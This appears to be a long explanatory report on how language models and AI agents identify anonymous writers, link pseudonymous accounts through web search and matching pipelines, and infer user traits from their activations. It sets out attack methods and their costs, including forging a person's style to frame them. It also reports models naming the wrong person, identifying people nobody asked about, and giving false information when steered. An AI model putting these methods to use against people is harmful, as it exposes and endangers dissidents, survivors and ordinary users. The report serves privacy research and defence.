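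Naming an author uses the same arithmetic as inferring a trait, but the base rate is much lower. If a text could be by any of a million people, the prior odds on each are about 1 to a million. If five independent clues are each 16 times as common in one person's writing as in everyone else's, together they multiply that person's odds by 16⁵, or 1,048,576, to about even. A specialist subject can raise the odds far more than one such clue, since it may rule out all but a few hundred people.

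However, the prior odds are not equal for every writer. Järviniemi gave Opus 4.7 a single bland sentence about a conversation with the writer's mother and insisted on a guess. When the model gave a name, the most common one was Scott Alexander, a popular blogger. With little evidence, it seems to fall back on writers whose work is common in its training data.

Naming an author is much harder when the model knows nothing about the candidates. In *Author Representation Strategies for Zero-Shot Authorship Attribution*, Habib, Adewumi and colleagues (2026) gave three small open models posts by bloggers from 2004 and a list of author labels that meant nothing to the models. The best model chose correctly 43% of the time from three candidates and 8% from fifteen, compared with 33% and about 7% for guessing.

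### A test on 18,677 texts

*Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author* (Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest test so far. The models were given one text at a time and had to name its author, even when unsure, along with their evidence and a confidence between 0 and 1. They had neither web search nor a pool of candidates, both of which Lermen, Paleka and colleagues (2026) had used in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*.

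A model could pass such a test without analysing the writing if its training data included the same text with its author's name. Desai and colleagues therefore used texts whose authorship had never been public or that appeared online after 22 September 2026, when Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5. Claude Fable 5.2 came out in November, but its training data ends in June, before the newer texts appeared.

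The largest set contains 15,136 anonymous peer reviews that 3,342 people wrote for the 2020 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML). One of the researchers had been the conference's program co-chair, and he ran this part alone so that his colleagues never saw the reviews. Fable 5.2 named the right reviewer for 55.5% of the reviews, or 50.2% if the name had to match exactly. Picking a reviewer at random would succeed about 0.03% of the time.

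| Texts | Claude Fable 5.2 (Anthropic) | Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | Gemini 4 Argon (Google) | GPT-6.1 Sol (OpenAI) | V4.1 Flash (DeepSeek) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15,136 ICML 2020 reviews | 55.5% | 48.8% | 37.7% | 22.3% | 5.4% |
| 398 private reviews by six volunteers | 56.0% | 41.2% | 40.7% | 9.3% | 2.5% |
| 120 language-technology papers (any co-author) | 46.2% | 34.7% | 31.7% | 22.5% | 7.6% |
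| 206 stories and novel excerpts | 32.0% | 19.9% | 18.7% | 22.8% | 2.4% |
| 1,258 Reddit comments (username) | 31.1% | 16.8% | 10.0% | 5.2% | 5.3% |
| 1,559 signed journal reviews | 21.4% | 15.2% | 16.9% | 13.0% | 5.7% |

Fable 5.2 scored lowest on the journal reviews, partly because AI had written many of them. Pangram, a program that detects AI-written text, flagged 770 of the 1,559 reviews. Without those, Fable 5.2 named 39% of all the reviewers and 78% of those who reviewed for *Nature* journals.

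Fable 5.2 was also well ahead of Opus 5.5 on a smaller set of Reddit comments when both ran at medium effort, so its lead in these tests isn't explained by extra reasoning alone. Stevens's trouble with Opus 4.8 was not a sign of lasting decline, since Fable 5.2, the same company's newest model, is the best yet at this task.

The Reddit result needs more care than the others. The researchers took comments of at least 200 words from 32 forums, and left out any that contained the username or sensitive disclosures. Fable 5.2 named 79% of the accounts behind comments in a forum for C++ programmers, but only 13% in one for questions about anthropology. Very active accounts were much easier to name:

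| Posts and comments in the same forum over a year | Comments tested | Fable 5.2 named the account |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 47 | 2.1% |
| 1–50 | 569 | 12.8% |
| 51–200 | 254 | 33.1% |
| 201–500 | 223 | 53.6% |
| More than 500 | 165 | 68.9% |

The most active accounts also contributed more comments, which raises the overall figure. In a count by account, Fable 5.2 named 26% of the 860 users at least once.

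A correct answer in this experiment is a username, which may not lead to a person. Most of the accounts had already posted in the forums the comments came from, so the comments' subjects matched what the model could have read. The experiment does not measure how often a model would connect someone's first account to a second one opened to discuss a different subject, such as an illness or an employer.

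### Text length and stated confidence

Longer texts are easier to attribute. Fable 5.2 identified who wrote 14% of the 29 stories under 500 words and 43% of the 30 stories over 4,000 words. Length may not be the only reason, since authors who publish long pieces may also be better known. Among the volunteers' reviews, it named the writer of 68% of the ordinary ones but only 31% of the much shorter meta-reviews, in which a senior reviewer sums up the others' opinions. Piper's 125 words are therefore a poor guide to how much text a model would need to identify an ordinary writer.

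An average accuracy of 31% or 55% understates the danger if a model's confidence helps separate its right answers from its wrong ones, as it does to a useful degree for the Claude models. Across the journal reviews, papers, stories and Reddit comments together, Fable 5.2 named the right author 27% of the time. It gave a confidence of 25% or more for a quarter of its answers, and 87% of those were right. Someone who acted only on these answers would have the right author for about 22% of all the texts, or four fifths of those the model got right.

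DeepSeek's model is an exception. Its stated confidence averaged 43% on the same texts, but it was correct about 5% of the time.

Asking a model several times who wrote a text helps only to a limited extent. When Desai and colleagues ran Fable 5.2 five times on the Reddit comments, it was right every time for 25% of them and wrong every time for 63%. Its answers were mixed for only 12%.

### Who is exposed

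The best predictor of whether a model can name a text's writer is its prior familiarity with that person. Desai and colleagues gave each model only a person's name or username, asked it twice to rate its familiarity with them from 0 to 3, and averaged the ratings. Fable 5.2 named the reviewer for 76% of the ICML reviews by people it rated 3, and for none of those by people it rated 0. Opus 5.5 named the writer for 40 of the 71 stories by people it rated at least 1.5, but for only one of the other 135.

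Public measures of fame show the same pattern. Fable 5.2 identified all 34 stories by authors whose books had more than 10,000 ratings on the book-review site Goodreads, and 4% of those by authors with no profile there. But the model's own rating is often a better predictor of whether it will identify a writer. Given one Reddit account that Opus 5.5 had identified and one that it had not, its ratings would put the two in the right order 89% of the time, compared with 78% for the number of posts. The number of posts is evidently an imperfect measure of how much of a person's writing a model has absorbed.

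Anyone can ask a chatbot how well it knows their name, but a low rating does not guarantee anonymity. Stevens's experience is one example. Gemini 4 Argon correctly attributed 126 Reddit comments, 70 of which came from accounts it had rated below 1.5. A model given only a name may not connect it with writing that it would recognise.

Models also identify more people when they can reason for longer. Desai and colleagues tested this on another sample of Reddit comments by varying how long the models could reason before answering. Fable 5.2 named about nine in ten of the very familiar accounts at every setting. For slightly familiar accounts, its accuracy rose from 8% at the lowest setting to 38% at the highest, but this group had only 19 accounts, so the exact size of the increase is uncertain. It named no unfamiliar accounts until the highest setting, where it named 8%. Opus 5.5 and Argon also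 improved most on slightly familiar accounts, much as reasoning helps models recall obscure facts.

Mills argues that models mostly name famous people and that ordinary people need not worry yet. The near-zero results for unfamiliar writers support this for complete unknowns. But a writer doesn't have to be famous to be named. Most of the ICML reviewers were presumably known only within their own field, and a busy Reddit account may belong to someone with no public reputation.

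### How much of this is style

Piper believes the models pick up tiny habits in her prose. If so, writing about a different subject offers little protection. If the models instead rely mainly on content, a writer might stay anonymous by leaving out a few telling details.

The clearest clue in a review's content is a citation of the reviewer's own work. Fable 5.2 correctly named 80% of the journal reviewers who cited themselves, compared with 17% of those who did not. Only 106 of the 1,559 reviews contained such a citation, though, so self-citation cannot explain most of the correct answers.

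Desai and colleagues also tried to measure how often a model could identify authors from topic alone. They used 34 recent papers that Pangram judged to be human-written, and let Opus 5.5 give two names for each, one junior researcher and one senior. It named a co-author of 12% of the papers from five keywords, 53% from the title and abstract, and 76% from the full text. The increase from 53% to 76% may not come from style, because the full text also adds a great deal of content, including detailed descriptions of methods and datasets and citations of earlier work, often the authors' own. The researchers also changed the question, asking who works on the problem when they gave the model keywords or abstracts, but who wrote the paper when they gave it the full text.

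The same check on 789 journal reviews produced a much wider gap. Opus 5.5 named 2% of the reviewers from the title and abstract of the paper under review, and 28.4% from the review itself, so it was not simply naming the obvious expert on each paper. The check does not separate style from content, because a review contains its author's opinions, pet concerns and favourite references.

To isolate style, an experiment has to hold the content fixed. Liu, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Style or Content?*, did this with English translations of the Bible, which put the same content into different words. They trained a classifier, a program that sorts texts into categories, to tell which of two translations a passage came from, and varied how many passages the two had in common. Their measure of this overlap is

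α = 1 − I(C;S) / H(S)

H(S) is the uncertainty about which translation a text comes from, and I(C;S) is how much knowing the passage reduces that uncertainty. When α is 0, the translations cover entirely different passages, so the content alone identifies the translation. When α is 1, they cover the same passages, so only the wording can distinguish them.

A classifier trained on different passages from each translation scored 94.9% on a test of the same kind. It scored only 55.3% on passages that appeared in both translations, where guessing gives 50%, because it had learned which stories belonged to which translation and almost nothing about style. A classifier trained on shared passages scored about 87% on both kinds of test.

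So a system can score very well on an apparent test of style without having learned anything about style. This also happened with the Reddit model, whose score dropped to 0.58 when topic no longer helped. Style alone can be informative too, as the 87% result shows. But choosing between two Bible translations is far easier than naming one person among millions, and Liu and colleagues tested a small classifier, so their numbers do not apply to Fable 5.2.

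One of Järviniemi's tests hints that Opus 4.7 recognised him by his style, and another hints that it recognised him by his content. In the first, he shortened one of his English texts from the end until the model stopped recognising him. Removing one convoluted sentence, about his anxiety that other people would dismiss something, reduced its correct answers from six in twelve to none. He takes this as a sign of style, though the sentence also reveals an attitude. In the second, the model still put him first after he translated his Finnish proof into English, which replaced all of the original wording but kept the unusual mathematics.

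Models probably use both subject and style, with the subject narrowing the field and style helping to choose among the people who remain. This fits the effect of AI rewriting, which changes the wording but keeps the content, and lowers accuracy without bringing it to zero. Nobody has yet measured how much each contributes for the best models. That would require many writers whom the models know well to write about the same facts.

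### The reasons a model gives

Models readily explain their answers. Fable 5.2 gave explanations that sound sensible for two correct attributions. It attributed a new *New Yorker* story to Joyce Carol Oates with 93% confidence, citing its fragmentary sentences, frequent openings with "For" and menacing speech without quotation marks. It identified a reviewer for *Nature Sustainability* as Caspar Kaiser with 27% confidence, citing the reviewer's claim to be mainly a wellbeing researcher, specialist position on economic growth and British spelling.

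Piper found some of the explanations absurd, although the names were correct. For example, ChatGPT told her that her teenage college essay was clearly by someone who would grow up to explain complex policy ideas. She suspects that models produce the name first and make up the reasoning afterwards.

Desai and colleagues checked whether such explanations are factually accurate. They extracted statements about the outside world from four models' explanations of ICML reviews and had Gemini 4 Argon look them up with Google. Of the 5,414 statements it could assess, it judged 95.9% to be true. This shows that the models seldom make up facts about the people they name, but they may still have chosen a name for other reasons and cited the facts afterward.

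A better test is to remove the clue the model cites and ask again. Opus 4.7 told Järviniemi that it recalled his writing about Goofspiel, a card game discussed in one of his texts. When he deleted the relevant paragraph, the model still named him in all six tries, so it didn't need that clue to identify him.

A model's explanation can still help readers judge its answer. Fable 5.2 was more likely to mention technical reasoning or particular earlier papers when it identified an ICML reviewer correctly, and more likely to cite the text's peer-review layout when it was wrong. An explanation that gives only generic reasons is therefore grounds for distrusting the name.

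### Wrong names and forged styles

Piper also tested messages by a close friend who has little writing online. Opus 4.7 failed to name the friend but named Piper and another person from the same private chat group. Given further passages, it named other mutual friends, and it attributed a different friend's writing to yet another mutual friend. Friends pick up one another's phrases and interests, so a model trained on little or none of a person's writing may name the best-known person who sounds similar.

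Järviniemi gave Opus 4.7 two short messages that revealed little more than that the writer was a Finn testing language models. In 30 tries, it named him 13 times and Kaj Sotala, another Finnish user of LessWrong, 17 times. An Estonian researcher who repeated the test got a fellow Estonian's name in eight of ten tries. Once one of the messages mentioned a training programme for AI safety researchers, seven of ten answers were correct.

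Information from the user's account can also distort the answer. One of Piper's readers got several wrong names for Piper's text, then noticed that most of them came from a list of favourite writers in the reader's saved preferences. After the reader deleted the list, Opus 4.7 repeatedly named Piper.

Piper expects that companies will soon paste anonymous reviews by former employees into a chatbot to find out who wrote them. Suppose a firm does this with a review by someone who has never published anything. The model's training data would include nothing by the real author, but it may include a popular blog about the industry by one of the author's colleagues. The model is then most likely to wrongly name that colleague, and its explanation will probably mention real similarities between the blog and the review.

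The best model, Fable 5.2, rarely makes confident mistakes. On texts other than the private and ICML reviews, it named the wrong person with at least 80% confidence in 0.3% of its answers, compared with 3.3% for Gemini 4 Argon. Over 10,000 texts, that would be about 30 confident misidentifications by Fable 5.2 and 330 by Gemini 4 Argon.

A model that knows a writer well enough to recognise them may also be able to write like them. Desai and colleagues gave Opus 5.5 the usernames of 565 Reddit accounts and the forum each one used, without any samples, and asked for two comments in each account's style. They then asked Opus 5.5 who had written the results:

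| Accounts | Number | Opus 5.5 attributed an imitation to the target |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar, and identified from real comments | 166 | 45% |
| Identified from real comments, but not familiar | 31 | 16% |
| Familiar, but not identified | 219 | 4% |
| Neither | 149 | 0% |

The same model wrote and judged the imitations, so it may have accepted some because they matched its own representation of the target, even where a friend would have noticed a fake. An imitation may also have succeeded because it was about the target's favourite subject. Even so, the result is a reason not to treat a model's attribution as proof. Someone who wanted to frame a well-known forum member could have a model write an offensive comment in that person's style, then show everyone that a chatbot names the victim as its author.

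## Matching a profile with outside information

Claude Fable 5.2 almost never named an unfamiliar writer. A model that can search the web can identify unfamiliar writers by building a profile from their posts and looking for a public page that fits. Deanonymisation means linking an anonymous or pseudonymous account to a person or to another account. When a model does this by searching, it relies mostly on what people say about themselves and much less on their writing style. An employer's staff page or a running club's results can therefore reveal the identity of someone who has never published anything.

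### How a few facts single out one person

About 8.3 billion people are alive. A yes-or-no question that splits a group in half supplies one bit of information, and 33 such questions can tell apart 2³³ people, or about 8.6 billion. Many facts supply more than one bit. A fact that is true of a share p of people supplies

bits = −log₂(p)

Suppose a forum user mentions living in a certain town of 100,000 people. About one person in 83,000 worldwide lives there, so this fact supplies 16.3 bits. Being a woman adds 1 bit, and having a birthday on 14 March adds 8.5. About 137 people fit all three facts. If she also keeps bees, and one in 200 of those people does, that adds 7.6 bits and brings the total past 33. There is still only about an even chance that nobody else fits, because 33 bits narrow the world's population to one person only on average. One more fact that is true of one person in twenty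 raises the chance to about 97%. As with clues to a trait, overlapping facts add fewer bits together than they would separately.

Ordinary records contain enough information to identify most Americans. Lermen and colleagues cite the computer scientist Latanya Sweeney's finding that 87% of Americans were the only person with their combination of ZIP code, birth date and sex. A rough calculation gives a similar figure. Over 80 years there are about 58,000 combinations of birth date and sex. In a ZIP code with 8,000 residents, an average of 0.14 other people share any one resident's combination, so the chance that nobody does is e^(−0.14), or 87%. Real ZIP codes vary widely in size, so the close agreement is partly luck.

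A person's tastes can also identify them. Netflix published its customers' film ratings for a competition, with the names removed. Arvind Narayanan and Vitaly Shmatikov matched some of these records to public profiles on the film site IMDb, using only a handful of films for each. Their method gave more weight to obscure films. In Lermen and colleagues' rebuilt version, a film rated by c people gets a weight of 1/log(1 + c), so a film with ten ratings counts almost four times as much as one with 10,000.

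In *From Weak Cues to Real Identities*, Ko, Jeong and colleagues (2026) repeated the Netflix attack with AI agents that had plain-English instructions and could write their own code. For each target, the agent received two to eight ratings, some with altered stars or dates, and had to find the matching record among 1,000. With eight ratings, every method succeeded at least 97% of the time. With two, GPT-5 found 79.2% of the targets, while the original method found 56.0% or 60.2%, depending on how much error in the dates it allowed. Claude 4.5 found 53.3%, fewer than the original method, but neither agent needed an expert to design its matching method.

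The original attack also needed a table of films, star ratings and dates. Forum posts aren't organized that way, so someone had to read them, and skilled investigators saved that effort for important targets, such as the founder of the online drugs market Silk Road.

### Naming people by searching the web

Lermen and colleagues tested whether an AI agent could identify people from their online posts. They chose 338 users of Hacker News, a forum popular with programmers, who had linked to their own LinkedIn pages, so the correct answers were known. A language model summarised each user's posts and removed names, usernames, web addresses and anything else that directly identified the person. An agent then searched the web and either named someone or gave up. It named 226 of the 338 users correctly (67%) and 25 wrongly, so 90% of the names it gave were correct. Each attempt cost between $1 and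 $4.

The agent did less well on two small groups of Reddit users. It named 13 of 25 academics correctly and five wrongly. Among 36 people who had posted about software careers, it named nine correctly and one wrongly. Without the obvious identifiers, many of the career posts could have come from almost any software engineer.

All of these people had revealed their identities before the researchers hid them. To test the agent on people who expected anonymity, Lermen and colleagues used 125 interviews that Anthropic had published, in which scientists described how they use AI. Anthropic had removed names and some other details. The agent tried to identify 33 scientists who had discussed their past research and proposed names for 11 of them. The researchers compared each name with the transcript and judged nine to be correct. This is an estimate, because there is no list of correct answers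 to check against.

Wen and Li (2026), in *AgentDoxx*, searched for the people behind all 1,250 interviews in Anthropic's collection, most of which are with people in other jobs. They kept a match only if the same person came up in at least three of four runs, which left 43 people, or 3.4%. Repeating the search removes random errors but not mistakes the agent makes every time.

### The four stages of large-scale matching

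It is hard to tell how much of an agent's success on the open web is due to the search engine. Lermen and colleagues therefore also built a system that matches one fixed set of profiles against another. They call its four stages extract, search, reason and calibrate.

A language model extracts a profile by condensing someone's posts into a short description. It might reduce hundreds of comments to "chemistry teacher, lives near Leeds, keeps bees, sings in a choir". In one experiment, a model first removed comments that revealed nothing about their writer.

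The search stage compares this description with those of all the candidates. A program turns each description into an embedding, a long list of numbers, so that descriptions with similar meanings get similar lists. It then treats two lists, a and b, as arrows and takes the cosine of the angle between them:

similarity = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

The result is 1 if the arrows point in the same direction. The comparison is fast enough for millions of candidates, and it can match "keeps bees" with "has three hives" even though the words differ. But it is imprecise. In a test on Reddit users, it ranked the right candidate first about 60% of the time and in the top 15 about 80% of the time.

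The system therefore needs the reason stage, in which a language model reads the shortlist and picks the best candidate. The model can detect contradictions that a similarity score obscures. For example, a candidate who keeps bees near Leeds but teaches five-year-olds is probably someone else. In two of the experiments, the model could also reject the whole shortlist, and a stronger model checked its choice.

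Finally, the system calibrates its answers by ranking them from most to least certain, so that an attacker can act only on the most certain ones. Usually the model states its confidence in each answer. One experiment instead used a tournament, in which a model repeatedly compared two proposed matches and chose the more plausible. This raised recall at 99% precision from 20.3% to 38.4%. But a tournament needs many targets, so it doesn't help an attacker who is looking for one person, and in another experiment it did worse than stated confidence.

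### From a known name to a hidden account

In the system's main test, Lermen and colleagues started with a real name and looked for a pseudonymous account, as a stalker or a suspicious employer might. They removed the direct identifiers from about 89,000 Hacker News accounts, then searched for the ones belonging to the owners of 987 LinkedIn profiles.

| Method | Recall at 90% precision | Recall at 99% precision |
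|---|---|---|
| Adapted Netflix attack | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Extract and search only | 26.3% | 4.4% |
| All four stages | 54.2% | 45.1% |

The 45.1% figure is less certain than it looks, because the same paper gives 33.0% for the same number of accounts and the same precision in a separate analysis of how the system performs with more candidates. The paper does not explain the difference. The older method was also at a disadvantage because it had to reduce each person to 332 yes-or-no attributes, such as a city or a programming language. Even so, both figures are hundreds of times higher than 0.1%.

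More candidates make the task harder, but only gradually. At 90% precision, recall fell from 68.3% with 1,000 accounts to 55.2% with 89,000. The researchers fitted a line to these results, in which every tenfold increase in accounts lowers recall by about nine percentage points. It predicts a recall of 45% with a million accounts, though nobody has tested that.

A second experiment was fairer to the older method, because both systems worked from the same information. Lermen and colleagues found 9,781 Reddit users who had written about films both in the site's main film forum and in at least one of five smaller ones. They treated each user's posts in the two places as separate accounts and reduced them to lists of films, estimated ratings and dates. At 99% precision, the new system matched 2.8% of the users and the older one matched none. At 90% precision, the new system's recall depended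 heavily on how many films a user had mentioned in both places:

| Films mentioned in both places | Users | Recall at 90% precision |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4,729 | 3.1% |
| 2–4 | 3,693 | 8.4% |
| 5–9 | 1,118 | 23.2% |
| 10 or more | 241 | 48.1% |

This is roughly what a calculation in bits of information predicts. Singling out one of 9,781 users takes about 13.3 bits, and knowing that someone discussed a film that a quarter of the users have discussed gives only two. Ten such films would give up to 20 bits, depending on how much the groups of users who discussed them overlap.

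People who abandon an account and open another are also at risk. In a third experiment, the researchers divided the comments of 5,000 Reddit users into an earlier and a later set, at least a year apart, and hid the later sets among 10,000 candidates. The system matched 67.3% of the users at 90% precision. The older method, which compared the forums people posted in, matched 0.4%. Someone who opens a new account to hide would probably be more careful than these users, who had no reason to change their habits.

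### When most targets have no match

In all three of these experiments, every target had a true match among the candidates. A real attacker rarely knows that. Most people on LinkedIn have no Hacker News account, and for them any answer is wrong. Lermen and colleagues give a formula for the effect on precision:

precision = π·TPR / (π·TPR + π·FMR + (1 − π)·FPIR)

Here π is the share of targets who have a match. The true positive rate (TPR), or recall, is the share of those targets whom the system matches correctly. The false match rate (FMR) is the share of those same targets whom it matches to the wrong candidate. The false positive identification rate (FPIR) is the share of targets without a match for whom it names someone.

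A system's precision depends on what share of its targets have a match. If all of 10,000 targets have one, a system with a TPR of 50%, an FMR of 3% and an FPIR of 2% gets 5,000 right and 300 wrong, a precision of about 94%. If only 100 of them have a match, the same system gets 50 right and three wrong, and it also names someone for 198 of the 9,900 people who have none, so its precision drops to about 20%.

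An attacker can respond by acting only on the most confident answers. Lermen and colleagues estimate that, even if only one target in 10,000 had a match, their system would find at least 9% of the matches at 90% precision. By the formula, this would require a false-alarm rate of about one per million targets without a match, but the researchers tested only 5,000 such targets. The estimate must therefore come from a cut-off at which none of the 5,000 set off a false alarm. If the true false-alarm rate at that cut-off were one in 5,000, precision would be about 4%. The test was too small to distinguish between these two rates, so the 9% is better treated as an optimistic guess from the attacker's point of view than as a measurement.

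### Easy targets and memorised posts

Lermen and colleagues acknowledge that their targets were probably easier to find than most. People who link their forum account to their LinkedIn page are not trying to hide, and they may reveal more about themselves in their posts. The researchers expect lower recall on truly anonymous accounts but see no reason for more false alarms. Even if they are right, precision would fall. If half of the targets have a match, then with the error rates from the example above, precision is 91% when the system finds 50% of the matches and 67% when it finds only 10%.

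The models may also have remembered some people instead of working out who they were, since they had probably read much of Reddit and Hacker News in training. Lermen and colleagues reply that the system did better when the models reasoned for longer, and that memory alone would not explain this. This is weak evidence against memorisation, because Desai and colleagues found that longer reasoning also helps models name people without any search.

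Wen and Li tested the role of memory by switching off web search. They took 822 people who had answered questions about themselves on Reddit under their real names, and had a language model use each person's public web pages to write an invented interview with them. They then removed the names and other direct identifiers. The five best set-ups, all with web search, identified between 47.0% and 48.3% of the people. Without search, three models whose weights anyone can download still identified 15% to 28%.

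In 22.4% of all the interviews, one of these models, Kimi K3, searched for the right name before any result had mentioned it, so it was checking a guess from memory. In another 19.1%, it searched for the name only after a result had shown it. When the researchers reran both groups without search, the model still got 81% of the first group right, compared with 25% of the second.

Finding the right page was the hardest part. Once the person's name appeared in the search results, the models identified them 91.2% of the time. This helps explain why people in some jobs are at greater risk of being identified than others. Averaged across the set-ups, the models confidently and correctly named 51% of the professors but only 6% of the actors. A professor's field, university and publications are easy to search and together point to one person, while a film credit applies to the whole cast.

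These interviews probably overstate the risk to ordinary people. Everyone in them had a public web page, and the invented answers drew on the same pages that the agents could find. Wen and Li warn against reading their figures as a rate for the population. Their 3.4% for Anthropic's real interviews came from a weaker model and a strict check, so it is not directly comparable with the result for the invented interviews, but it suggests that results from real conversations can differ greatly from test results.

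Ko and colleagues also gave an agent 30 real ChatGPT conversations, masked, that contained private matters. It named one person, correctly, by combining an affiliation, a research topic, a rough location and the dates of certain events. Most of the other conversations only narrowed the search to a broad group.

### What a model associates with a name

Once a profiler has a name, they can ask a model for private information about that person, though this produced little in 2023. *Quantifying Association Capabilities of Large Language Models* (2023) reports that models seldom gave the right email address or phone number when given only a person's name.

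*What Do LLMs Associate with Your Name?* (Staufer and Morehouse, 2026) presents a tool that lets people check what a model associates with their name. The tool gives the model unfinished sentences such as "Jane Doe's eye colour is bl" and finds the most common completions. Some of these sentences end with the first two letters of the true answer, and others end with random letters. The tool also compares the results with those for "this person", to reduce the effect of answers that the model would give about anyone.

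In one study, 303 people in the EU each chose three facts about themselves and tested GPT-4o, now an old model, on them. Its top guess was right 45% of the time. It did best on sex (94%), sexual orientation (84%) and native language (77%). It was right about occupation for only two of 30 people and about date of birth for 4%. It got none of the nine medical conditions or four phone numbers right.

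Most of the successes are therefore facts a stranger could guess. A first name usually reveals sex, a surname often suggests a language, and "heterosexual" is right for most people. Staufer and Morehouse argue that GPT-4o was not simply giving the most common answer, because it also did fairly well on less common traits such as blue eyes. But the two-letter hints could explain this, since "bl" suggests blue and rules out brown. The comparison with "this person" should remove some of that help, but perhaps not all.

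Some evidence suggests that GPT-4o had learned something about a few participants. It got 61% of the facts right when people had seen or put them online, compared with 32% of the rest. The gap may partly reflect which facts people put online. The evidence is much clearer for celebrities. GPT-4o and GPT-5 gave their full dates of birth with a precision of at least 83%, which they could not have done by guessing.

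Newer models have information about more people, as the tests on anonymous reviews showed, so a repeat of this study might find more. But most private individuals are probably at greater risk from an AI agent searching for their name than from a model recalling facts about them. *Profiling for Pennies* (2026) divides what AI agents can expose into facts they find by searching, facts they infer from context and deeper profiles they assemble from many pieces. A name makes all three easier, because the agent can search for it directly and discard pages about other people.

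### Use against individuals

People used cross-referenced data against one another before language models could help. In 2006 the internet company AOL published its users' searches with numbers in place of names. Reporters soon traced one number to a woman in Georgia through her searches for local businesses and people with her surname. In 2021 a Catholic news site matched commercially available phone data, including signals from the dating app Grindr, to a senior American priest, who resigned.

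Ko and colleagues used a web-connected agent to re-examine the AOL searches. They picked 40 histories that kept mentioning the same places, jobs or interests, and removed any in which users had searched for their own names. For ten of the 40 users, the agent proposed a name that the researchers could confirm from public evidence. This one-in-four rate does not apply to AOL users in general, because the researchers had chosen promising histories. But old searches about illness, debt or a divorce could now be linked to those ten people by name.

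Lermen and colleagues describe the best evidence here on fraud, an experiment by Fred Heiding and others, including Lermen. AI agents searched the web for information about their targets and wrote each one a phishing email, a message meant to trick the reader into clicking a link. The agents built comprehensive profiles of 88% of the targets, and people clicked on the links about as often as on those in emails by human experts. A fraudster who had also found a target's anonymous posts could use details the target had never mentioned under their own name, such as a worry about money.

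Lermen and colleagues also warn that governments could unmask dissidents and journalists, and that companies could connect forum posts to customer records for advertising. These are predictions, but the low price makes them plausible. At $1 to $4 per attempt, trying to identify 1,000 members of a support group for abuse survivors would cost at most $4,000.

An AI agent can identify someone even when nobody intends it to. Ko and colleagues gave agents two tables of ten people, one with names or customer numbers and one without, in which exactly one person appeared in both. They asked an ordinary business question, such as whether customers who write more reviews also spend more. Claude 4.5 identified the shared person in 77% of the cases and GPT-5 in 13%. These tables are far simpler than a company's real records, but an analyst who asks a harmless question could still receive a name they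 didn't ask for.

The name may also be wrong. In Wen and Li's experiment, some models found the right person in their search results but gave a different answer. In 81.6% of these cases, they named another specific person. A harasser could then pursue that person over posts they never wrote.

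## What a chatbot infers and remembers about its user

A company that runs a chatbot seldom has to work out who its users are, because many have signed in with an email address. It can learn much more about them from their conversations, and the resulting profile can exist in two places. During a conversation, the model's internal numbers reflect the user's apparent age, income or mood, and these numbers influence its replies. The company may also keep a memory between conversations, in ordinary text that the user can at least partly read.

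### Reading a trait from inside the model

A language model processes text in layers. At each layer, it represents every token (a word or part of a word) as a long list of numbers called activations. Nobody assigns meanings to these numbers, but a small program called a probe can learn to predict a trait of the user from them.

Chen, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI*, trained probes on LLaMa2Chat-13B, now an old model, in which each list has 5,120 numbers. They had language models write thousands of conversations with invented users of known age, gender, education or social class. After each conversation they added an unfinished sentence, such as "I think the age of this user is", and recorded the activations at its last token. The probe then learned a weight θ for each of the 5,120 activations x. To read a new conversation,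 it multiplies each activation by its weight, adds up the results and turns the total into a probability:

p = σ(θ₁x₁ + θ₂x₂ + … + θ₅₁₂₀x₅₁₂₀), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Each category, such as "adolescent", has its own probe. A total of 0 gives a probability of 50%, and a total of 2 gives 88%. The best probes were right 94% to 98% of the time on invented conversations that were not used to train them.

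Invented users may be easier to classify than real ones, as with the SynthPAI comments. In *User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation*, Holmov, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested probes on real conversations, using three small open models. They used the F1 score, which combines precision and recall and is at most 1. Probes trained on prompts that opened with an obvious cue about the user scored 0.98 or 0.99 on similar prompts, but only 0.39 to 0.43 on natural conversations. Probes trained on natural conversations scored 0.70 to 0.72 on such conversations.

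For the natural conversations, the researchers asked each model multiple-choice questions about the user, such as whether their income was low, middle or high, and scored the probes on whether they predicted the model's answers. A probe can therefore predict a model's guess correctly even when the guess is wrong.

Anthropic's researchers have developed a way to read a model's activations without choosing in advance which traits to look for. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one copy of a model to describe activations in words and another to rebuild the activations from the description. A description scores higher when the second copy rebuilds the activations more accurately. Some descriptions mentioned a user's gender or occupation, which the model could have worked out from the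 conversation.

The method helped explain why an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English messages in Russian, Arabic or another language. In one case, the method's descriptions referred to Russian before the user had mentioned vodka, and the model still replied in Russian when the researchers changed the vodka to champagne. The model had apparently guessed, on very little evidence, that the user's first language was Russian. The researchers traced the fault to training examples in which someone had translated the prompt into English but left the answer in the original language. The descriptions contain many false details, so the researchers trust recurring themes more than any single statement.

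### Changing the trait and the answer

A probe can find a trait that has no effect on what the model writes. To test for an effect, researchers change the activations and see whether the answer changes too. Chen and colleagues did this by adding a multiple of a direction v, which a second set of probes had learned to associate with the trait:

new activations = x + N·v

They set N to 8 and asked 30 questions per trait, such as how to style one's hair for a formal event. GPT-4 then had to identify which of two answers the model had written for, say, an older adult and which for an adolescent. For every trait, it was right on at least 28 of the 30 questions.

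Many such differences are harmless, but in one case the model gave false information about the user's options. When asked about travel to Hawaii, it at first suggested both direct and connecting flights. When the researchers set the user's social class to low, it said that there were no direct flights. Suggesting a cheaper flight instead might have helped someone with little money.

Editing one trait can also change others. In one of Holmov and colleagues' models, editing a trait changed the model's answers about that trait 78% of the time, compared with 13% for a random edit of the same size. But it also changed the answers about the other twelve traits 37% of the time. An edit meant to make the user seem poorer might therefore also make them seem less educated. The researchers also found that a model's inference about whether the user means harm affects whether it refuses a request.

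### When nobody asks for personalisation

Adding numbers to a model's activations shows that a trait can affect its answers, but ordinary users only hint at their traits. Yan, Wu and Le (2026) tested such hints in *Locating and Controlling Implicit Personalization in Large Language Models* by writing pairs of conversations on the same topics. Only one conversation in each pair contained cues, such as a mention of Kwanzaa or the slang phrase "no cap", and neither stated the user's race, gender or age. Each conversation ended with a request for five films, without any instruction to consider the user's background.

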